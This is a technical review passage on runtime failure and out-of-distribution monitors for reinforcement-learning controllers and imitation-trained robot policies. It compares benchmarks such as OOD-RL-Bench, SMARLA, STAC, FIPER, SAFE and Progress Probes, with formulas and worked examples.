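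*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind a sensory anomaly and the second a semantic one. The two can mix, because a policy's actions shape its later inputs. An image classifier may mislabel a strange photograph, but the wrong label doesn't affect which photograph it receives next. In a closed loop, one strange reading can lead to a bad action, and a small fault can carry the system far from its training data.

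The same feedback makes monitors harder to evaluate, because a policy's inputs change during a run even when nothing is wrong. A spacecraft coming in to land starts high and fast and ends nearly still. If a monitor's score rises towards touchdown with or without a fault, it would appear to detect any fault that begins halfway down.

### How the scores work

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a reading $x$ lies from the average $\mu$ of the normal data, taking into account how much each number varies and which numbers vary together:

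$$z = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the normal data. Two readings might each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The pair (1, 1) then scores about 1 and the pair (1, −1) scores 20, even though 1 and −1 are equally ordinary on their own. The formula's weakness is that it treats the normal data as one rounded cloud. For example, a lander's leg sensor reports 1 when the leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. If its readings average 0.4, the formula counts a reading of 0.4 as perfectly normal for that sensor, even though the sensor can only report 0 or 1.

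*Reconstruction error* makes no assumption about the shape of the data. A network called an autoencoder learns to compress normal readings into fewer numbers with a function $f$ and to rebuild them with a function $g$. The score is the error in the rebuilt reading:

$$z = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

Readings unlike the training data should come out badly, but a flexible autoencoder sometimes rebuilds them well too.

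Both scores can look at single states, so neither will necessarily react to a weak motor. For that, a monitor can use a *dynamics model*, a network trained on normal runs to predict the next state from the current state and action. With $M$ such networks, each trained on a different sample of the data, the monitor can measure *ensemble disagreement*, the spread of their predictions $\hat{s}^{(m)}$ around the mean prediction $\bar{s}$:

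$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar{s}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The networks' predictions tend to agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little. But the formula never uses the state that actually followed, so if the motor weakens while the cart is in a familiar state, all the networks can make the same wrong prediction and the score stays low.

*Prediction error* fills this gap by comparing prediction and outcome. In the best-known version, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), each network outputs a range of possible next states. The monitor draws $K$ guesses from each network and keeps the smallest error:

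$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Taking the minimum avoids an alarm when several outcomes are plausible, as when a leg hits the ground and may or may not bounce. The method still depends on a good dynamics model, because a large error can mean either that the physics has changed or that the model never learned the relevant part of it.

The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is a way of adding up any of these scores over time. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. If $e_t$ is the error at step $t$, $\nu$ its normal average and $k$ a small allowance for noise, the running sum is

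$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Suppose the normal average is 1.0, the allowance is 0.2 and the alarm threshold is 1.5. A fault begins at step 4 and raises the error to about 1.6.

| Step | Error | Error minus 1.2 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 (fault begins) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
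| 7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 (alarm) |

No single error here is far above the normal 1.3 at step 3, but four in a row are enough to raise an alarm. A brief glitch, such as one error of 2.5, would lift the sum from 0 to only 1.3, which is too low for an alarm, and the sum would then fall by about 0.2 per step. CUSUM therefore suits lasting faults and can miss short ones. It also adds up any slow rise in the error during a normal run.

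### Benchmarks from 2021 to 2024

Early benchmarks differed in which faults they included. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro changed the physics of cart-pole and a pendulum and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They tested detectors only on the variants in which the trained policy failed, so their results don't show whether the detectors also raise alarms about harmless changes. Their detectors measured uncertainty in the policy's outputs, as did those in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

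In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) chose faults too mild to cause a quick failure, since a crash is easy to detect. They tested a detector that combines prediction error with CUSUM on seven simulated tasks, using policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. The AUROC, averaged over four prediction models, was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults but only 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. The alarm also went off on roughly 10 per cent of normal steps, a rate that Danesh and Fern wanted to cut by orders of magnitude.

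Both benchmarks used faults that were either constant or random from one step to the next. Nasvytis and colleagues pointed out that a smudge on a camera lens produces errors that persist. They added random noise to a policy's readings and then, partway through the run, made each step's noise depend on earlier noise without making it larger. PEDM barely detected the change, with an average AUROC of 0.59, because each transition still looked plausible. Their detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics over the last ten steps and measures how easily random splits isolate the result from normal data. On cart-pole, DEXTER with CUSUM raised the alarm after 13 to 23 steps on average, and PEDM with CUSUM after 79 to 199. PEDM did better on severe changes to the physics of cart-pole, scoring 0.90 or more while DEXTER scored at most 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both detectors.

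### OOD-RL-Bench

*OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026) is the most systematic comparison of detectors by type of fault. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew trained a Deep Q-Network to solve LunarLander, a simulation in which a craft must land gently by firing one of three engines or none at each step. The state consists of eight numbers for position, velocity, tilt, rotation and leg contact. Once the network had solved the task, they fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault always began at step 166.

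Besides the scores above, the eight detectors included *window statistics*, which summarise the last few steps, and a *density estimate*, which measures how much normal data lies near a state. The eighth detector estimates *Lyapunov divergence*, which is how fast neighbouring trajectories move apart.

Mittag and colleagues injected five of the faults by editing the recording of a finished run. They injected the other four while the policy was flying the craft, because an actuator fault changes where the craft goes next and no edit can reproduce that.

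To remove the effect of normal drift, they compared each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a fault-free run from the same start. Under the usual comparison of steps before and after the fault, Lyapunov divergence had an AUROC of 0.90, but it also scored 0.81 on runs with no fault. Under the matched comparison, it fell to 0.54, close to guessing, while PEDM fell only from 0.94 to 0.87.

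The table shows the detector with the highest matched AUROC for each fault. "Normal steps flagged" is the share of normal steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps. "Delay" is the average number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm at the detector's own threshold. A run without an alarm counts as 334 steps, the number left in the run when the fault starts.

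| Fault | Injected | Best detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every reading | recording | window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly drop to zero | recording | window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | recording | window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| All readings shift and spread out | recording | density estimate | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
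| Readings arrive late | recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
| Engine command sticks | live | density estimate | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| All movements larger | live | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | live | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |
| Movements grow gradually | live | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |

Detecting four of the five sensor faults is practically a solved problem, at least when the faults are edited into a recording. The policy never received the corrupted readings in those tests, so the craft flew normally throughout. With a real sensor fault, the policy would react to the false readings, and the results could differ.

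No detector was best at everything. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, followed by window statistics with 0.839, and the other six ranged from 0.730 down to 0.495. CUSUM had the lowest average and did not lead even on gradual drift, the fault that should suit it best. The density estimate succeeded on the stuck engine by responding to the unfamiliar places where the craft ended up, since the log records the policy's command rather than what the engine did. It would presumably respond in the same way to a strong wind.

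Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a real state from the same flight, at most ten steps old, and two successive late readings form a real transition. The only inconsistency is that the recorded action comes from a later moment than the reading, so a model that takes the action into account has an advantage. That advantage shrinks when the policy repeats the same action for several steps.

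The main-engine fault is difficult to detect partly because the benchmark labels every step after step 166 as faulty, even though the physics is normal whenever the main engine is not firing. If the main engine fired on 30 per cent of steps, a detector that judged each step separately and recognised every altered one would still reach an AUROC of only about 0.65. The measured 0.636 may therefore be a better result than it appears.

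PEDM detects the fault that enlarges all movements much better when the fault is large. It scored 0.927 when every movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.608 when movements were 15 per cent larger than normal. A real motor that loses strength slowly would probably spend a long time in the range that PEDM can hardly detect.

PEDM's long delays come mostly from its threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score in a set of normal transitions. The other detectors mostly used a high percentile of normal scores, so they raised alarms sooner but were more likely to raise false ones. On the fault that enlarges all movements, window statistics had an AUROC of 0.899, almost as good as PEDM's, and responded after 27 steps, compared with PEDM's 297. An operator who needs time to react would prefer window statistics here, despite their lower ranking.

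All these numbers come from one policy on one task. In November 2026 the same group extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six tasks, with ten deep reinforcement learning policies per task. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) proposed a detector that predicts each transition forwards and backwards in time and compares the two fits. This detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, followed by PEDM with 0.917 and DEXTER with 0.905.

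A control experiment showed that the backward model was unnecessary. A version with only the forward model had about the same AUROC and a shorter delay, and the paper recommends that version. The largest measured gain, 0.040, came from averaging the score over 20 steps. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) had also found that simple methods can perform well. Its detector uses only an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to the training data, yet it matched or beat detectors that needed about 600 times as much computation.

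November's high scores don't show that July's hard faults are solved, because the main comparison used only faults whose severity the researchers could control on all six tasks. These were noise, dropped readings, shifted readings and stuck actuators. Late readings and action-dependent dynamics were left out because each had a severity the researchers couldn't control on four of the six tasks.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

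All the measures in OOD-RL-Bench count a detector as correct if it responds to the fault, even if the policy copes and the craft doesn't crash. One of Danesh and Fern's tasks shows that a policy can cope. In Acrobot, a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line and loses a point for every step it takes. Sensor noise lowered the policy's average score only from −79 to −91. Danesh and Fern's best prediction model detected the sensor faults on this task perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but stopping the arm at each alarm would mostly have interrupted attempts that were going to succeed a little late.

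Examples of failure in familiar conditions are just as easy to find. The cart-pole controller that Zolfagharian and colleagues tested drove off the track in 99 of 1,000 runs, without any change to the physics, the sensors or the range of starting positions. A monitor that detects unusual transitions would have found none. A monitor that checks single states might flag the cart as it nears the edge, but if one in ten of the "normal" runs used to fit the monitor ended the same way, it would classify those states as familiar too.

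In tests on one real robot, unfamiliarity was only weakly related to failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five unfamiliarity scores on a robot running π0.5, the demonstration-trained policy mentioned earlier, which completed 40 per cent of its tasks. The scores reached a balanced accuracy of 0.54 to 0.64 on tasks like those used to build the monitor, and 0.55 to 0.70 on new ones. Guessing gives 0.5. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) defines balanced accuracy as the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm.

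How well unfamiliarity predicts failure may depend on what the monitor measures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which also concerns policies learned by imitation, argues that a camera image matters less than the policy's internal encoding of it, since the policy bases its actions on the encoding. Its monitor also checks for several unfamiliar observations in a row, because errors are then likely to build up until the policy can't recover.

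The size of the change also matters, as an experiment outside reinforcement learning shows. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitored a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). Their monitor for unfamiliar conditions checks four simple properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges.

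| Test images | Network wrong | Monitor rejects | Rejected although the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% | 15% |
| Strongest fog | 29% | 95% | 67% |
| Strongest random noise | 82% | 100% | 18% |

The figures in the table are shares of all images in each row. On ordinary images, 21 per cent of the rejected images contained an error, compared with 20 per cent of all images, so rejecting images at random would have worked almost as well. Fog raised the error rate by only nine percentage points, yet the monitor rejected nearly every image. With strong noise, the network was usually wrong, so rejecting every image was mostly justified. A more sophisticated monitor might do better on ordinary images, but it would still measure the image rather than the network's mistakes.

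Defenders of these monitors can reply that they are not meant to predict failure. Safety engineers specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, and their evidence of safety applies only there. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats out-of-distribution detection as a way to notice when the system has left that domain or the part of it that the training data cover. On this view, an alarm means that the safety evidence no longer applies, so it can be correct even if the run goes well. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) fits this view. It defines unfamiliarity by the probability of a transition, and its statistical guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not failures.

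The reply is sound, but it limits what an operator may conclude when no alarm sounds. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that recognises traffic signs. If the car is built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but barely present in the training data. An unfamiliarity monitor could in principle flag both. The car may also fail on a sign that the data covered well, because training produced a network that never learned it. The monitor is unlikely to flag that sign, since it resembles the training data.

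The reply also does not address the problem of needless alarms. Dario and colleagues combined their unfamiliarity monitor with a check of the aircraft's position and a third monitor that checks the network's internal activations. Together, the three caught about half of the errors on ordinary images but also rejected correct results on 31 per cent of all images, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for safety-critical use. The activation monitor alone caught about as many errors as the unfamiliarity monitor and rejected fewer than half as many correct results. On the noisiest images, however, it caught only about 6 per cent of the errors, while the unfamiliarity monitor caught them all.

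## Monitors that read the policy's own values and activations

A monitor for unfamiliar conditions has little to detect when a policy fails under ordinary ones, as the cart-pole controller did. Other monitors use numbers that the policy computes while choosing an action, such as its estimates of future reward, the range of actions it might output, and its *activations* (the outputs of the neurons inside the network). These numbers may differ between good and bad runs even when the observations look alike.

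### How SMARLA turns Q-values into a warning

SMARLA, the monitor that Zolfagharian and colleagues built for DQN controllers, is an early example. At every step it uses the controller's Q-values to estimate the chance that the current run will end in a safety violation.

Its training runs on cart-pole contained 424,962 different states, far too many for a program to learn anything about each one. SMARLA therefore sorts states into buckets. It divides the Q-value of each action by a fixed width $d$ and rounds up:

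$$\phi_d(s) = \left(\left\lceil \frac{Q(s,a_1)}{d} \right\rceil, \dots, \left\lceil \frac{Q(s,a_n)}{d} \right\rceil\right)$$

Suppose $d = 0.2$ and the Q-values in some state are 0.95 for "left" and 0.52 for "right". Dividing by $d$ gives 4.75 and 2.6, which round up to (5, 3). A second state with Q-values 0.83 and 0.58 gives 4.15 and 2.9, which also round up to (5, 3), so SMARLA treats the two states as the same, regardless of the cart's position. A third state with Q-values 0.79 and 0.58 maps to (4, 3), so SMARLA treats it as different from the second, even though their Q-values are closer together than those of the first and second states.

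A width of 0.11 worked best on cart-pole and divided the states into 1,659 buckets. SMARLA represents a run as a list of 1,659 zeros and ones, with a 1 for each bucket the run has visited. The list doesn't record the order of the visits or how many times the run visited each bucket.

A *random forest* then learns to distinguish the lists of safe runs from those of unsafe runs. The forest averages the estimates of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the runs. For cart-pole, it learned from 2,200 runs, of which 215 were unsafe. During a new run, SMARLA updates the list and recomputes the estimate at each step. The estimate jumps if the cart enters a bucket visited mostly by unsafe runs, and it can fall again if the cart later enters buckets typical of safe runs.

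Sometimes a run reaches a bucket that no training run visited. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe two responses, stopping the run or ignoring the bucket. They chose the second because such buckets were rare in their tests.

The width $d$ needs tuning for each task. Wide buckets mix dangerous states with safe ones, and narrow buckets are so numerous that each appears in too few training runs. The right width also depends on the scale of the rewards. It was 0.2 for the simulated highway but 5 for mountain car, where rewards run into the hundreds.

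### Three alarm rules and their results

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on DQN controllers in three simulated tasks, with 1,000 new runs of each. In mountain car, a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of the right-hand hill, and a violation means rolling over the left edge. In highway driving, a car must keep up its speed in three-lane traffic for 30 steps, and a violation is a collision.

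The simplest alarm rule is to wait until the forest's estimate reaches 50 per cent. SMARLA can also compute an interval around the estimate $\bar p$ from the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the $m$ trees' outputs:

$$\bar p \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

An operator who wants to avoid late alarms can raise the alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50 per cent, and one who wants to avoid false alarms can wait until the lower end does. In the table, "steps left" is the lead time.

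| Task | Alarm when 50% is reached by | False alarms | Average step of alarm | Average steps left | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | upper end | 2 | 21.0 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Mountain car | estimate | 1 | 32.5 | 62.7 | 32 |
| Mountain car | lower end | 1 | 44.4 | 50.8 | 19 |
| Cart-pole | upper end | 11 | 41.4 | 104.5 | 67 |
| Cart-pole | estimate | 2 | 48.8 | 96.5 | 46 |
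| Cart-pole | lower end | 0 | 56.9 | 83.4 | 8 |
| Highway | upper end | 46 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Highway | estimate | 40 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Highway | lower end | 38 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1 |

With the upper-end rule, SMARLA caught all 132 violations on mountain car, all 99 on cart-pole and 40 of 59 on the highway. On mountain car and cart-pole, waiting for the lower end shortened the warning by 20 to 25 steps on average and prevented only a few false alarms. The lower-end rule can't respond sooner than the others on any single run, but on the highway it appears to do so on average. The averages cover only runs with an alarm, so the lower-end rule must have missed some of the collisions that the other rules caught late.

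The highway results vary widely with the measure. The upper-end rule produced 40 detections and 46 false alarms, so about 47 per cent of its alarms were right, but Zolfagharian and colleagues also report a precision of 96.3 per cent for this task.

Most of the gap comes from weighting. The higher figure is the average precision of "unsafe" and "safe" verdicts, weighted by how common each kind of run is. Safe runs made up 94 per cent of the total, and "safe" verdicts were right in 895 of 914 cases, or 98 per cent. The alarm counts above therefore give a weighted precision of 95 per cent, even though most alarms were false.

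The rest comes from timing. The 96.3 per cent covers verdicts at a single step, from step 10 onwards, and seems to use the estimate instead of the upper end. A false alarm at step 3 that has lapsed by step 10 doesn't lower this figure, although in a real car it would already have triggered the brakes. From step 10, SMARLA judged 96.6 per cent of runs correctly, or about 34 mistakes in 1,000 runs, whereas the alarm counts imply 65. Step 10 is also late for this task, since the collisions that SMARLA caught happened at about step 7 on average.

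Zolfagharian and colleagues tried to improve the highway results by counting how often a run visited each bucket. This made the verdicts more accurate late in the run, but it raised false alarms under the upper-end rule from 46 to 67.

### What SMARLA takes for granted

SMARLA predicts safety from Q-values, which estimate reward. In the three tests, every violation ended the run, and rolling over the left edge or hitting another car also carried an explicit penalty. The Q-values therefore contained information about violations, which is partly why the method worked. If a robot arm lost no reward for passing too close to a person, its Q-values might be the same whether or not it did so.

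SMARLA handles this problem better than a monitor that raises an alarm when Q-values are low, because the forest learns from labelled runs which patterns come before a violation. But it can learn a pattern only if safe and dangerous states have different Q-values.

A more direct solution is to estimate safety separately. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) trains a second network to predict the total future cost of safety violations, and uses the prediction to adjust the rewards while the policy learns. On cart-pole, with a cost of 1 for leaving the track and no discounting, this prediction would equal the probability of leaving the track.

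Even a sum of safety scores can mislead, since several good steps can outweigh one disastrous one. *TAIL-Safe* (2026), which concerns policies learned by imitation, replaces the sum with a minimum. If $h$ is a safety score that is negative whenever something has gone wrong, then

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \min\big(h(s_t,a_t),\; \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))\big)$$

Suppose the scores over four steps are 0.8, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.6. Their sum is 1.7, which is positive despite the negative score at the third step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the minimum formula gives −0.2 at the third step, −0.18 at the second and about −0.16 at the first, so the value is negative from the first step and can serve as a warning.

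Learned Q-values can also be wrong, and for SMARLA these errors matter most in the states where the policy makes its mistakes. If the network rates a dangerous state as highly as a safe one, the policy will steer into it, and SMARLA may group the two states together. The history of the run may still reveal the danger, but the current Q-values will not. Q-values also depend only on the current state, so a weakened motor does not affect them until the cart reaches an unusual state.

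*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows how much such errors can matter. Its experiment added a safety filter, which overrides dangerous actions, to policies trained by reinforcement learning on two simulated navigation tasks. Violations fell sharply but did not stop when the filter used a learned value to recognise danger, whereas there were none when it simulated the consequences of each action instead.

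Another limitation of SMARLA is that its interval measures only how much the trees' predictions differ. All the trees were trained on the same set of runs, so their predictions can be similar but wrong. The interval therefore doesn't justify Zolfagharian and colleagues' interpretation that there is only a 2.5 per cent chance that the true probability of a violation lies above the upper end.

The interval also depends on the number of trees. If 100 trees give an average of 45 per cent with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the upper end is 52.8 per cent, which triggers the alarm. With 400 trees and the same average and spread, the upper end is 48.9 per cent and there is no alarm, although the danger is the same. In practice, the upper-end rule works like a somewhat lower threshold on the average, which drops further when the trees disagree.

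Finally, the training and test runs came from the same simulator and controller. Catching 99 of 99 violations shows that SMARLA recognises failures like those it learned from, but not how it would perform on a real cart. Collecting enough failures may also be impractical. The simulated humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes would need about 24 million episodes to produce 215 falls.

SMARLA requires Q-values and a short list of possible actions. Most of the large robot policies that researchers monitor today have neither, because they learned by imitating human demonstrations and output continuous movements. Researchers can train a separate value estimate for such a policy, as *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) does for a two-armed robot that assembles sandwiches. Its network scores every camera frame, and the score can fall when something goes wrong and rise again if the robot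 recovers. Most newer monitors, however, use the policy's actions or activations directly.

### Signals in the actions

Many imitation-trained policies plan several movements at a time. Such a policy might output the next 16 movements, called an *action chunk*, carry out the first eight and then plan again. The old and new chunks overlap for eight movements. If successive chunks keep differing where they overlap, something may be wrong.

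STAC, short for "statistical measures of temporal action consistency", samples many chunks at each planning step and compares the old and new distributions over the overlapping movements. Comparing just two chunks works poorly because these policies are random by design. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, two samples from a working policy can differ completely. Over the run, STAC adds up the differences between the distributions and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from successful runs.

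Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested STAC on diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations and produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In a simulated box-closing task with altered box sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs. Three monitors that compared camera images with earlier ones raised an alarm on all of these successes. The best version of STAC raised an alarm on 7 per cent of them and detected 99 per cent of the failures.

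STAC is much weaker when a policy consistently pursues a wrong plan, such as putting an object in the wrong place or standing still. In tests mostly of such failures, it caught 44 per cent. Agia's full monitor, Sentinel, therefore adds a vision-language model, a general AI model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. Together they caught 93 per cent but raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. At the time of the tests, the vision-language model took about 14 seconds to answer, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but too slow when it is about to hit something.

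In ten successful and ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair, STAC detected eight of the failures and raised one false alarm. Sentinel detected all ten, also with one false alarm.

FIPER, the monitor from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, also samples many chunks, but it measures how scattered they are at a single moment. It uses *entropy* because variance can be misleading. Suppose a policy can reach for either of two objects, and of eight sampled movements, four go 10 cm left and four go 10 cm right. The variance is 100 cm², although the samples show two clear plans. If the eight samples were instead spread evenly from 7 cm left to 7 cm right, the variance would be only 21 cm², although they would show no plan at all. Sorting the samples into narrow bins and computing the entropy gives 1 bit in the first case and 3 bits in the second, so entropy correctly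 ranks the second case as more uncertain.

FIPER combines this score with a check for unfamiliar observations. The check uses two networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to copy the first network's outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network matches the first closely only on observations similar to its training data, so the gap between their outputs measures unfamiliarity.

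FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores are high. Across five tasks with imitation-trained policies, it caught 91 per cent of failures but also raised an alarm on 35 per cent of successful runs. A higher threshold cut false alarms to 16 per cent and detections to 72 per cent. When either score could trigger the alarm alone, FIPER caught every failure but raised a false alarm on 95 per cent of successful runs. Requiring both makes sense if unfamiliar scenes are often harmless, as in the box-closing test, and if even a policy that is working well is sometimes undecided.

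The same experiments raise doubts about adding up scores over a whole run, as STAC does. This method detected failures late, and its detections relied largely on failed runs lasting longer than successful ones, a difference that elapsed time alone would show.

Sampling also takes time. According to *ReAP*, the policy π0.5 takes 67 milliseconds to plan on its own, but 224 with STAC and 225 with FIPER. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids most of this delay by comparing only the chunks that the policy has already produced, and combines the result with a Mahalanobis distance on the activations of the policy's last layer. Taking fewer samples need not reduce accuracy. *SAFE* (2025) tested versions of STAC on three policies and found an average AUROC on new tasks of 0.74 with one sample and 0.65 with ten.

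### Signals in the activations

Obtaining a network's activations takes no extra computation, because the policy has to compute them anyway. *SAFE* proposes a monitor of the same name that learns from both successful and failed runs of vision-language-action policies. When these policies fail, their last-layer activations tend to move into the same region, even on different tasks. A small network learns to recognise this region. One version, SAFE-MLP, turns the activations at each step into a number between 0 and 1 and adds these numbers up. The other, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with a memory of earlier steps.

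SAFE requires a label for whether each training run succeeded, but not for when a run went wrong. It was tested on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, all trained on demonstrations. The real-robot test used 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks.

SAFE is useful because it also works on tasks for which it has no training runs. Across four simulated tests, the average AUROC of SAFE-MLP fell only from 0.81 on known tasks to 0.78 on new ones. The average for a monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.80 to 0.67, and its AUROC in one test fell from 0.88 to 0.53, although it had learned from the same failures. A new task produces new activations whether or not the robot is doing well, so distance from earlier runs becomes a poor indicator of failure.

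*ReAP* compared these monitors on a real robot running π0.5, also trained on demonstrations. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5.

| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| FIPER | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

FIPER was the best of the three monitors on cubes but no better than guessing on cloth. An operator could hardly have predicted this from its average performance on other tasks.

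Other monitors read more specific parts of the network. *OGAM* (2026) checks whether the policy's *attention*, the weights that determine which parts of the image influence the output, falls on the object named in the instruction. Four vision-language-action policies, all trained mainly on demonstrations, completed every task with the original instructions. When the researchers reworded the instructions, success rates fell to between 48 and 92 per cent. The monitor detected 87 to 100 per cent of the failures and stopped 3 to 5 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. Most of the undetected failures were physical ones, in which the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it.

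### Progress Probes

Failures on real robots are expensive to collect and can damage equipment. In *Progress Probes P²* (October 2026), Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues use only successful runs to ask whether the policy's activations reveal how much of the task remains.

In a successful run of length $T$, the remaining share at step $t$ is $1 - t/T$, so the labels come from the clock and need no human judgement. A *linear probe*, which is just a weighted sum of the activations $z_t$, learns to predict this share. During a new run, the monitor compares the prediction with the share that would remain in a successful run of average length $\mu_T$:

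$$s_t = \big(w^{\top} z_t + b\big) - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\Big)$$

Suppose successful runs take 200 steps on average. At step 100, half the task should remain. If the probe outputs 0.8, the score is 0.3, which means the robot is well behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, and ignores robots that are ahead of schedule.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on π0.5, fine-tuned on 5,000 demonstrations in simulation and on 360 for a real robot arm. The simulated test used 300 successful and 300 failed runs. For the "new tasks" column, they trained each monitor on three of the six tasks and tested it on the other three. FAIL-Detect is the monitor from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, here applied to the policy's activations.

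| Monitor | Learns from failures | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | yes | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| SAFE-LSTM | yes | 0.923 | 0.859 |
| Progress Probes | no | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| FAIL-Detect | no | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| FIPER, unfamiliarity only | no | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| FIPER, entropy only | no | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| STAC | no | 0.477 | 0.482 |

As in the SAFE experiments, the performance of monitors that measure unfamiliarity dropped the most on new tasks. STAC did no better than guessing, despite its good results on diffusion policies, so a signal that works for one kind of policy may fail for another.

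The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per check, compared with 0.12 for SAFE-MLP and 550 for a vision-language model that estimates progress from video. The vision-language model, fine-tuned on successes and failures, had an AUROC of 0.922, only slightly better than the probe's.

These AUROC figures describe whole runs, and the probe does less well at detecting failures early. Its AUROC for individual steps was 0.788. With the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, it had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19 per cent by halfway and 64 per cent by the end. SAFE-MLP detected 77 per cent by the end, but on average raised its alarms later.

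Part of the score depends only on elapsed time. If successful runs take 200 steps on average, a run still going at step 260 has an expected remaining share of −0.3. Even if the probe correctly estimates that 5 per cent of the task is left, the score is 0.35, higher than for the robot in the earlier example that was badly behind at step 100. The monitor could therefore stop a slow robot just before it succeeds. It would also tend to miss a robot that makes steady progress towards the wrong result.

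The activations do, however, add information beyond elapsed time. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same score with probes on other networks. In this comparison, probes on π0.5 reached an AUROC of 0.93, while probes on the vision-language model it is built on reached 0.88. Learning to predict movements seems to make a network's activations more informative about progress.

On the real robot, the probe's step-by-step AUROC ranged from 0.92 for moving a bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. Its reported average is 0.78, the highest of any monitor, but the simple mean of its six results is 0.72. FAIL-Detect has a lower reported average than the probe, at 0.69, but a higher simple mean, at 0.76. The reported averages may come from pooling the steps of all tasks.

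The coffee-bean AUROC of 0.26 is also odd, because it means that the probe usually scored failing steps lower than successful ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans are too small in the image to change the activations much. But when trained only on other tasks, the probe reached 0.84 on the same runs, which this explanation does not account for. With only ten failed runs per task, chance may play a large part.

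### From imitation back to reinforcement learning

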